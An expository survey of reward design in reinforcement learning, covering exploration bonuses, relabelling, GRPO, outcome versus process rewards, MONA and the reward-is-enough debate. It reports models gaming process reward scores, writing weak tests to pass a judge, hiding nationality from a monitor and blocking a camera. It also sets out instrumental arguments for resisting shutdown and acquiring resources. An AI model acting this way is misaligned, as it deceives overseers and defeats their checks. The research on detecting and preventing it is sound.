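On Montezuma's Revenge, rewarding an agent for errors in predicting the next observation was worse than giving it no bonus. The researchers had made the game repeat some of the agent's actions at random, so an agent close to a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because the unpredictable crossings kept earning it the bonus, as a noisy television would.

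The score of 2,497 without any bonus suggests that exploration was only part of the early difficulty. According to Burda and colleagues, even a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. Some early agents may therefore have reached rewards but failed to learn from them. Agents with the new bonus also trained for far longer, about 2 billion frames per run in most experiments.

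Burda and colleagues counted exploration bonuses from later games as part of the return, but not the points scored in those games. They included later bonuses because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to explore. They excluded later points because the agent could otherwise collect an early reward, lose on purpose and restart to collect it again.

The agent only occasionally completed the first level, which has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors closed, even though opening those would earn points immediately. The bonus worked well for getting the agent to try a nearby object, but not for getting it to save keys for much later.

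*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines the method by sampling the target numbers from a normal distribution to make the bonuses more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar screens.

### Relabelling failures as successes

A robot that tries to push a box to one spot and pushes it to another has failed, but it has also shown how to reach the other spot. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) built a learning method on this idea in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Their policy takes a goal as an input along with the state, and training has four steps:

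1. The agent attempts a goal and receives −1 for each step at which it hasn't met the goal and 0 when it has.
2. It stores every step of the attempt with these rewards.
3. It stores the same steps again with a new goal, such as the state it finally reached, and recalculates the rewards for that goal.
4. It trains on a mixture of the original and relabelled steps.

In the 20-step corridor, an agent that gets only three cells in has now stored a successful trip to that cell. It can learn to reach nearby cells first, and from there it will sometimes reach more distant ones. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from steps that a different policy produced, as Q-learning can.

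Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a row of bits, which the agent had to flip one at a time to match a target pattern. Relabelling raised the longest row that a neural-network version of Q-learning could solve from 13 bits to 50, which have about a quadrillion possible patterns. With relabelling, a simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide, and pick up and place objects almost perfectly, though it learned none of these tasks without it.

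The researchers then replaced the sparse reward with dense ones based on the object's distance from the target or on changes in that distance. With these rewards, the agents solved none of the robot tasks, with or without relabelling. The researchers suggest that the agents may have failed because the dense rewards measured something other than success, which was defined as bringing the object within a fixed distance of the target. They also suggest that, because the dense rewards penalised moving the object the wrong way, an agent that couldn't yet control the object might learn not to touch it. The result applies only to these simple distance-based rewards, and the researchers accept that a reward designed with more knowledge of the task could work.

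Relabelling helps only when reaching the substitute goal teaches something useful for the real one. A chess program that relabels its lost games as if losing had been the goal learns how to lose, and a robot that never touches the box learns only to leave it where it is.

Relabelling can also mislead the agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a ball thrown at a bumper lands on the left one time in ten. Relabelling stores the throws that land on the left as successful attempts to reach the left, and gives the other throws different goals. An agent that learned only from the relabelled throws would greatly overestimate its chance of reaching the left.

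### Starting close to the goal

For the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues also began half of the training attempts with the box already in the robot's gripper. More generally, a designer can start the agent one or two steps from the goal and move the starting point farther away each time the agent's success rate passes a threshold. At each stage, the agent only has to learn a short stretch before it reaches states it already knows how to handle.

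In the 20-step corridor where mistakes have serious consequences, an agent moving at random makes 20 correct moves in a row about once in a million attempts. Suppose the designer ends each attempt at the first wrong move, starts the agent next to the goal and moves the start back one cell after every success. With a learning rate of 1, the agent needs an average of two attempts to learn each new cell, so it learns the whole route in about 40.

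The starting point mattered a great deal in the Doom maze. When Pathak and colleagues started each attempt at one of 17 places chosen at random, some of them close to the vest, even the agent without a curiosity bonus could learn the task. That agent never succeeded in the 270-step version, although the reward was the same.

If the designer doesn't know which states lead to the goal, a recorded demonstration can supply them. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen started their agent near the end of a game that a person had played. Whenever the agent matched or beat the person's score for the rest of the game in at least 20% of attempts, they moved the start slightly earlier. The trained agent scored 74,500, about nine times the average that Burda and colleagues reported for their bonus. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Salimans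 and Chen's agent didn't face randomly repeated actions and could benefit from memorising a sequence of moves.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) needs no human demonstration. It saves the game whenever it reaches a new kind of situation. It then reloads one of the saved games and explores at random from there, so it doesn't have to repeat the route there. The best routes it finds serve as demonstrations for training a policy that can cope with random variation. These policies scored over 43,000 on average, and over 650,000 when the researchers supplied extra knowledge about the game. The highest score was nearly 18 million, above the human world record.

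The methods that mastered Montezuma's Revenge depended heavily on controlling where each attempt began. This is easy in a game that a program can save and reload, but a robot that has dropped and broken a cup can't go back to the moment before the drop. Staged starts also need a known goal or a demonstration to work backwards from.

### Exploration as an objective of its own

Relabelled goals and easier starts help the agent pursue an objective that someone has already chosen. An exploration bonus adds another objective, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the usual arrangement as a weighted sum of the intrinsic and external rewards, in which either weight can be zero.

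An agent that seeks only novelty may abandon useful behaviour because it is no longer new. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the novelty bonus alone, the agents found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. They sometimes scored well because they needed keys to reach new rooms. But once they had interacted with the same objects many times, they had no reason to keep doing so, and their scores didn't stay high.

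Even agents that also received the game's points often kept putting themselves in danger after collecting all the points they could reliably get, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This habit does little harm in a game, but an animal that had it might die before it could breed.

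Bailey's simulated animal would have a similar problem with food if novelty were its only reward. With a bonus of 1/√N, its hundredth meal at a familiar place would earn a tenth as much as its first meal somewhere new. Curiosity might still help the animal leave offspring eventually. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, argues that intrinsic motivations lead to knowledge and skills that the animal later uses to obtain resources. However, a novelty bonus is the same whether or not what the animal learns will help it breed.

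One reply is that the bonus can fade once it is no longer needed. Baldassarre notes that hunger returns when an animal's reserves run low, whereas curiosity about a particular thing tends to disappear permanently once the animal has learned it. A count-based bonus fades similarly. In the three-step corridor with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1/√N for staying in the first cell is worth about 10/√N in total. After about 150 visits, this falls below the 0.81 for walking to the goal. The designer can also reduce the bonus to zero on a schedule.

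This reply is convincing only if the agent has another reward it can already obtain reliably. Forbes and colleagues found that scores on Montezuma's Revenge fell as they reduced the bonus. Pathak and colleagues found something similar with curiosity as the only reward. Their agent, trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros., covered an average distance of 319 when tested on the third. When they continued training it on that level, it reached a point it couldn't pass, its bonus almost disappeared, and its average distance fell to 98. In an open environment, the bonus may never fade, because new situations keep arising.

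### Failures that remain

Belikov's September 2026 research agenda, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes several ways agents can keep earning intrinsic rewards without exploring much. One is to watch noise. Another, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy", is to keep playing with something easy to control.

This can happen when the agent is rewarded for empowerment, a measure of how much its actions determine what happens next. In a grid cell with four exits, the agent's choice of action can determine up to 2 bits of information about the next state. A dial that the agent can turn to any of 16 settings in one step offers up to 4 bits, so the agent can get more reward by turning the dial forever than by walking around the grid. Rewarding information gain instead doesn't remove the problem, because each throw of a fair die provides about 2.6 bits.

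Another failure comes from rescaling the rewards. Suppose an agent visits 10, 20 and 30 rooms in three attempts, and the designer adjusts the novelty scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the agent visits only 2, 3 and 4 rooms in later attempts, the same adjustment produces the same scores, so the rewards don't reflect the drop in exploration.

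Belikov suggests combining intrinsic rewards so that each makes up for weaknesses in the others, but doubts that any change to the agent alone can stop it from camping. Belikov therefore proposes making energy scarce. In a planned predator-and-prey environment, every action uses energy, and low energy makes movements weaker and less predictable. Food restores energy but earns no reward. An agent that plays with a toy for too long would lose control of its movements and so lose its empowerment reward, which would give it a reason to look for food.

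The planned tests include a controllable toy and a noisy television, and will measure how long agents spend on toys and how much of the environment they visit. Belikov has not yet reported results. Even if the remedy works, the agents would seek food to keep earning their intrinsic rewards, and would still not aim to produce offspring.

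## Rewarding outcomes or steps when training language models

The exploration methods above help agents that start with no knowledge of their task, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including worked solutions to mathematics problems, so it may find a correct answer on an early attempt. Its reward can still be very sparse, with a single score for thousands of tokens. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward gives feedback on each intermediate step.

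### Scoring answers against their group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used form of the group-based training described earlier, which compares several attempts at the same question. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its score, or advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With 16 answers, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

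| Correct answers out of 16 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each correct answer | 3.87 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.26 | −1.00 | −3.87 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a group in which all 16 answers are wrong. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶) contain no correct answer. The figure is 98% at a success rate of 0.1% and 19% at 10%. The model also learns nothing when every answer in a group is correct, which happens in about 85% of groups if it succeeds 99% of the time.

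Even a useful group doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem, because every token in an answer gets the same credit, as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out.

### What DeepSeek-R1 achieved with outcome rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a strong pretrained model could get with outcome rewards alone. In *DeepSeek-R1* (also published in *Nature* that September), Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They applied reinforcement learning without first training the model on worked examples of reasoning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

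Simple rules determined the reward. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran the model's code on test cases for programming problems. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format, but the rules did not check whether the reasoning was sound.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and the limit on an answer's length was 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers increased it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although training did not reward these subsidiary behaviours directly.

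The starting accuracy of 15.6% isn't enough to work out how many groups would have been useful, because that depends on how the successes were spread across problems. If the model had had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, only 7% of groups of 16 would have contained no success. If it had always solved 15.6% of the problems and never solved the others, it would have learned nothing from any group. Real sets of problems fall somewhere in between. *TailSFT* (2026) adds that what a model learns from easier questions may carry over to harder ones that it can't yet solve.

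Guo and colleagues chose not to use neural networks to judge answers or steps in reasoning tasks because they had observed that models learn to exploit such networks during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the networks would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. In addition, the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

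With this freedom, DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly reduced performance. They also used learned models of human preferences to reward helpfulness on general questions, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. Guo and colleagues consider large-scale reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable automatic check.

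### Why pretraining makes a sparse reward workable

Suppose a solution requires 50 correct choices. A model that gets each one right half the time succeeds about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 90% per choice it succeeds about once in 200, and at 95% about once in 13. By raising accuracy on each choice, pretraining can therefore make the search practical without teaching the model to solve the whole problem reliably. Guo and colleagues explain their results similarly. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

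Researchers call the probability that a model gives to good responses its coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that this is how predicting the next token prepares a model for later training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the idea by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation:

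| Model | Before training | After training with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation by chance. After the researchers trained it on examples that raised its starting rate to 42.8%, it reached 100%.

They then trained a model on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised the rate to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for five key steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%. A starting rate of about 4% was enough for the quotation but not for the mathematics problem, so the starting rate alone can't predict whether a sparse reward will work.

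These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the prominent view that it mainly makes existing successful behaviour more likely. The evidence is that models without this training often catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. A trained model that solves it 60% of the time is far more useful on the first attempt but has little advantage by the 256th.

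Clay and colleagues argue that this limit comes from sparse rewards and that an accurate dense reward can overcome it. Their mathematics experiment is a best case, since someone had to know the solution to define the partial credit, and the model could already solve the problem occasionally. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, reducing its success rate to zero, it learned to earn more partial credit from the dense reward, but its success rate stayed at zero.

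### Rewarding progress towards a correct answer

A process reward model is a neural network that scores the latest step of a partial solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) prompted much of the early enthusiasm for such models with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained some networks on labels for each step and others on labels for whole solutions, then used each network to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The networks trained on step labels picked better solutions, whatever the amount of training data. One reason is that solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning also pass a check of the final answer. However, the model that wrote the 500 solutions had not been trained to get high scores from these networks. Scoring solutions reliably is much harder when the scores serve as rewards during training, because the model is then trained to raise them.

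A step can be correct without being useful, since a model could restate the question forever without making a mistake. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. A step that raises this chance from 20% to 50% gets a reward of 0.3. Restating the question gets 0, and a mistake that lowers the chance from 50% to 10% gets −0.4.

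These rewards add up to the final result, 1 or 0, minus the chance of success at the start. They have the potential form described earlier, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting, so they don't change which solution is best. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a more general version of this. It also proves that rewarding the chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, can favour the wrong behaviour. For example, ten steps that left the chance at 60% would earn 6, while a three-step solution that raised it to 70%, 90% and then 100% would earn only 2.6.

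Estimating the chance of success requires a model to complete the solution many times from each step. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and argue that it should differ from the model in training. A prover that always fails would give every step a score of zero, and one that recovers from any mistake would never penalise a mistake. The estimates are also noisy. With 16 completions, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

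Setlur and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict progress. Searching for solutions with these networks was over 8% more accurate than with networks that judged only outcomes, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient.

### How models exploit step scores

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained on scores from process reward models earned nearly perfect scores while solving less than 4% of problems.

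*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes much of this problem to adding up the step scores. Suppose one solution has four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has three steps scored 0.8 each. The first has the higher total, 2.8 against 2.4, although its third step is probably wrong. The paper instead values a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, which is 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A model can no longer make up for a bad step by adding high-scoring ones.

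With this change, models trained on step scores reasoned about as well as models trained on checked answers, after 30% as many training steps. The best model in the experiments also received checked answers for a tenth of its training data. Using the minimum also has a weakness, because one mistaken low score can give a correct solution a low score overall. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will reject at least one step in 64% of correct 50-step solutions.

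Other repairs try to improve the judge or limit its influence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains the judge against a second network, which alters correct steps to introduce errors the judge will miss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method for programming tasks that rewards reasoning only if the code runs correctly. A model can't earn this reward with persuasive reasoning and broken code, but the reward also can't help it on problems where its code always fails.

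### Whether outcomes are harder to learn from in principle

Outcome rewards contain less detail than step rewards, but a learner can recover some of the missing detail by comparing many attempts, just as someone who has seen enough restaurant bills for different combinations of dishes can work out the price of each dish. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie do this with a fixed set of recorded attempts. They look for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then train on those step rewards.

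Errors could in principle cancel out in the totals and remain hidden. If the estimate for one step is too high by 0.5 and the estimate for the next is too low by 0.5, the sum is still right. But when many different attempts pass through the same state, the data combine different beginnings with different endings, and large errors would show up in some of the totals. For attempts of H steps, this leads to an upper limit on the error in a policy's estimated return, which is proportional to

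H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and how often that action appears in that state in the recorded attempts. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

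This reassurance is weaker for language models than it sounds. To keep the error limit constant, n must grow with H³, which is a million for 100 steps, although a learner may need far less data than the limit implies. C can also be very large. When each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, so C compares the probabilities of whole answers. If a new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each of 100 tokens, it is about 14,000 times as likely to write the whole answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related way of training language models.

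Outcome rewards pose a further difficulty for agents that gather their own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that explores efficiently with outcome rewards if a limited range of data can cover everything the possible policies might do. But they also construct a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback. Doubling the number of unknown quantities in the reward increases the attempts needed with step feedback about fourfold, while it squares the lower limit on the attempts needed with outcome feedback.

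*The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, gives more modest figures for training a network to check solutions. It claims that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20-step solutions and 21.7 for 100-step ones. Both figures equal n/ln n, where n is the number of steps, so they depend heavily on the thesis's theoretical assumptions. Designers can also compromise by labelling only every k-th step, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls partial supervision.

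### Dense feedback from a teacher

Several methods published in 2026 give a model feedback on every token without a process reward model. The model writes an answer, and a teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. A typical reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(model's probability)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is 0.59. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions.

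The teacher can be a stronger model or the same model with extra information, such as the correct answer. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the model as its own teacher in this way and notes that the feedback remains informative when every answer in a group is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the model feedback on its attempt and let it reconsider each token. On difficult questions with pass-or-fail rewards, their method needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

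According to *SIPO* (2026), a teacher that knows the answer can also mislead, because it is often overconfident and penalises long reasoning too heavily. This is probably because a teacher that already has the answer has little need to check it, whereas checking was one of the habits that DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed as its accuracy rose. *SIPO* has the model judge its answer in two contexts and uses the difference between the resulting probabilities. If both contexts make the word "wait" less likely by the same factor, the penalty cancels out.

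The method also uses the task reward to set the overall direction of training and the teacher mainly to divide credit among the tokens. Without the task reward, a model would learn to imitate its teacher even where the teacher was wrong. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise combines a pass-or-fail reward with feedback from a teacher.

### Limiting plans that nobody understands

The choice between outcomes and steps also affects safety. An agent rewarded for outcomes may learn a long plan that its designers don't understand, and if the measure of success has a flaw, the plan may exploit it without anyone noticing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive to learn such plans. At each step, the agent maximises only

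r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent gives no weight to later rewards, as if the discount factor were zero. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because any foresight comes from the overseer, who has to judge the action without seeing its results.

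In the corridor with a bonus of 1 for each step forward, an ordinary agent paces back and forth because it counts the bonuses it can collect later. An agent trained with MONA compares only the 1 for going forward with the 0 for going back, so it walks straight to the goal.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, giving the ordinary agents the same rewards as the MONA agents. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being correct but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led the model to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests. This result held across ten runs of each method, but the researchers had first instructed the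 model to program badly so that it had room to improve.

In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewrite. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It made nearly perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

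The third setting was a small grid world in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could push in both boxes by first blocking the camera with one of them, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

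These benefits came from making the agent ignore later rewards. Step rewards alone didn't produce them, since the ordinary agents received step rewards too. In the loan experiment, the monitor supplied step rewards, but a model trained the ordinary way still learned to get around it.

MONA's protection also depended on where the approval came from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how the task turned out after a fixed copy of the model finished it, the MONA model went back to encoding nationality. Progress rewards also depend on how completed solutions turn out, so although they are the step rewards that best preserve the original objective, they lose much of MONA's protection.

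### What approval costs

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting a flaw within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

MONA may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and champion Lee Sedol, because experts at first thought the move was a mistake. Rewarding approved plans discourages good plans that the overseer can't recognise. The agent can still exceed the overseer's own level, because an overseer can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised. Guo and colleagues left their model's reasoning unconstrained partly to allow for ways of thinking that people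 wouldn't have taught it, but those who worry about incomprehensible plans see this freedom as the danger.

The disagreement depends on how much the designer trusts the measure of success. In Go, the rules define winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When an agent can influence its own evaluation, an incomprehensible plan with a high reward may be brilliant or cheating, and the designer can't tell which from the reward. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They expected their advice to change as agents became more capable and cheating harder to detect.

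### Deciding for a particular task

If a program can check the result reliably and the agent can't affect the check, an outcome reward is the natural starting point. The designer can sample 16 answers to each training question and count the questions that have both right and wrong answers. If many do, the model can learn from the outcome reward, and a process reward would add another target for it to exploit.

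If the model produces no right answers to most questions, the designer can begin with easier questions, train the model on some worked solutions, or use a teacher. Progress rewards are another option when a suitable prover exists. In every case, it makes sense to keep checked answers in the training and to track accuracy alongside the scores, as with any hand-made reward.

Even a reliable check of the final answer may accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. This matters little if people will use only the answer, but it matters a lot if they will rely on the explanation, as in teaching. In that case, step labels are worth collecting even if the model could learn from outcomes alone.

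The case for MONA-style approval is strongest when an agent's early actions affect how its later ones are judged, as when it writes its own tests, and when the designer can't accept even rare hidden failures. The approach requires an overseer who can judge how useful each step is likely to be, and steps small enough that no single one can do serious harm.

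## What behaviours a single high-level reward brings with it

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward depended only on its final answers and their format, yet the model also learned to check its work. Bailey relies on the same effect on a larger scale when he rewards a simulated animal only for surviving offspring. Whether this works depends on which behaviours the environment requires, and the same reward may produce behaviours that the designer doesn't want.

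### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious version of this claim. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the single purpose of maximising an agent's reward in its environment. Perception, planning, language and social skill will, on this view, appear while an agent pursues almost any one goal, as long as its environment is rich enough. Sutton co-wrote the paper, but its claim goes further than the reward hypothesis in his textbook, which concerns only whether rewards can express every goal.

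"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To keep its reward high, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It may also have to bluff so that other animals don't steal its store. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness needs to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they are. It would do even better if it could follow conversations to predict the next mess and encourage young children to make less of it.

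Silver and colleagues argue that a reward can produce abilities it does not specify. The claim would be trivial if the designer had to write a separate reward for each ability, such as naming objects correctly. Their most extreme example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. It first has to recognise pebbles, pick them up and find its way to beaches. It can collect more if it understands the tides, uses vehicles and persuades people to help. Eventually it might quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation to collect them.

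The hypothesis also suggests why an agent has an ability. A designer can train a network to distinguish crocodiles from logs, but the network's objective doesn't explain why telling them apart is useful. For an animal that has to stay alive, the reason is obvious, and so are the consequences of an error, which differ depending on whether the animal is in the water or on the bank.

### How much help the learner needs

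Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly an agent will learn these abilities, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will succeed in practice. Their main example is AlphaZero, which developed its own openings and endgames but was helped by search and an evenly matched opponent.

"Reward is Enough" allows for a reward at every step that measures progress towards the goal. It doesn't claim that one reward at the end of a long life would be enough, and it says an agent can't learn from a long or endless stream of experience without intermediate feedback.

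This makes the pebble example easier than it looks. An agent on a beach can pick up a pebble by chance on its first day, and each improvement in its methods gets it more pebbles. If the agent were rewarded only for founding a corporation, it would probably never receive a reward. Bailey's animal is closer to this second case, because finding food earns nothing by itself. A simple high-level reward is therefore easier to learn from if small successes also earn some of it.

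Agents need some abilities before they can learn them. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues attribute such knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines.

### Why the choice of reward still matters

Silver and colleagues expect the emergence of intelligence to be "quite robust to the nature of the reward signal". Even if they are right, the choice of reward can still matter. The pebble collector and the kitchen robot might both learn to persuade people, but the collector would do so to get pebbles and the robot to get a clean floor. Better planning and language would help the collector strip more beaches, and its reward would give it no reason to leave any alone.

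In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that a kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. In a milder version, suppose a child's mess reduces the robot's reward by 0.1 every day, even though the robot cleans it up, while permanently locking the child out of the kitchen reduces it by 0.5 once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mess would reduce the total discounted reward by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the robot gets more reward by locking the child out. With a discount factor below 0.8, it gets more by continuing to clean.

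A designer could add a penalty for locking people out, or have a person inspect and judge the kitchen, as Silver and colleagues suggest in a footnote. Glukhov replies that the robot then depends on a person to supply the constraints and recheck them whenever the family gets a new pet or has another child. He adds that a more capable robot needs more constraints.

Glukhov's example is consistent with reward producing abilities, since a robot that removed every source of mess would still need to perceive and plan. But it shows that the abilities an agent learns depend on the easiest way to earn the reward. A robot that has locked the children out doesn't need to learn how to encourage them to be tidy. A designer who wants a particular subsidiary behaviour therefore has to check that the agent can't earn as much reward without it.

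### Explaining abilities after the fact

Another criticism is that the hypothesis can explain any ability once someone has observed it. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by reward, so saying that maximising reward in varied circumstances requires intelligence comes close to repeating the definition. Critics can also nearly always think of a reward that an observed behaviour might have served.

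Glukhov similarly argues that the typical person who starts an innovative business can expect to gain almost nothing, or even lose slightly, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. One can save the theory by adding a sense of calling and personal fulfilment to the reward until the total is positive, but then it is no longer clear what the innovator is maximising, or how they could know.

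Glukhov compares the hypothesis to behaviourism, a school of psychology that explains behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had tried to answer this comparison in advance by noting that their agents can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but considered them less important than an individual's history.

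These objections are stronger against explanations of animals and people than against predictions about artificial agents, because only the artificial agents have rewards that a designer wrote down and can read. For example, a designer could predict that a simulated squirrel will learn to bluff only if other animals steal its nuts, then test this by training agents in environments with and without theft. *Reward is enough* contains no such experiments, only existing examples such as AlphaZero and agents trained on Atari games.

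### Why many objectives favour survival and resources

Some subsidiary behaviours may be predictable without knowing the reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to stay in existence, keep its present goals, improve its abilities and technology, and acquire resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. Some writers add power or influence over others to the list.

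Suppose the pebble collector collects one pebble a day by hand and its discount factor is 0.99 per day. Its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 pebbles, and it loses all of them if someone switches it off. It therefore has an incentive to stay on, even though nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

Now suppose the collector can spend ten days building a cart, collecting nothing in that time, and then collect three pebbles a day. This plan is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 300, or about 271. The collector should therefore build the cart, and by the same reasoning it should acquire land, money or helpers if they raise its future income enough. If it looked less far ahead, with a discount factor below about 0.90, the ten lost days would outweigh the benefit of the cart.

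The argument is much weaker for a short errand. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. Even with a long-term reward, survival matters only as a means. Bailey's animal, for example, would be rewarded more for leaving five surviving offspring and dying than for living on and leaving two.

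### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied which actions are best under most reward functions in a given environment, rather than under just one.

In a small example, an agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or go to a hallway. From the hallway it can enter room A or room B, where it then stays. The hallway, the two rooms and the off state each have a fixed reward, which the agent gets for every step it spends there. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it should end up wherever the reward is highest.

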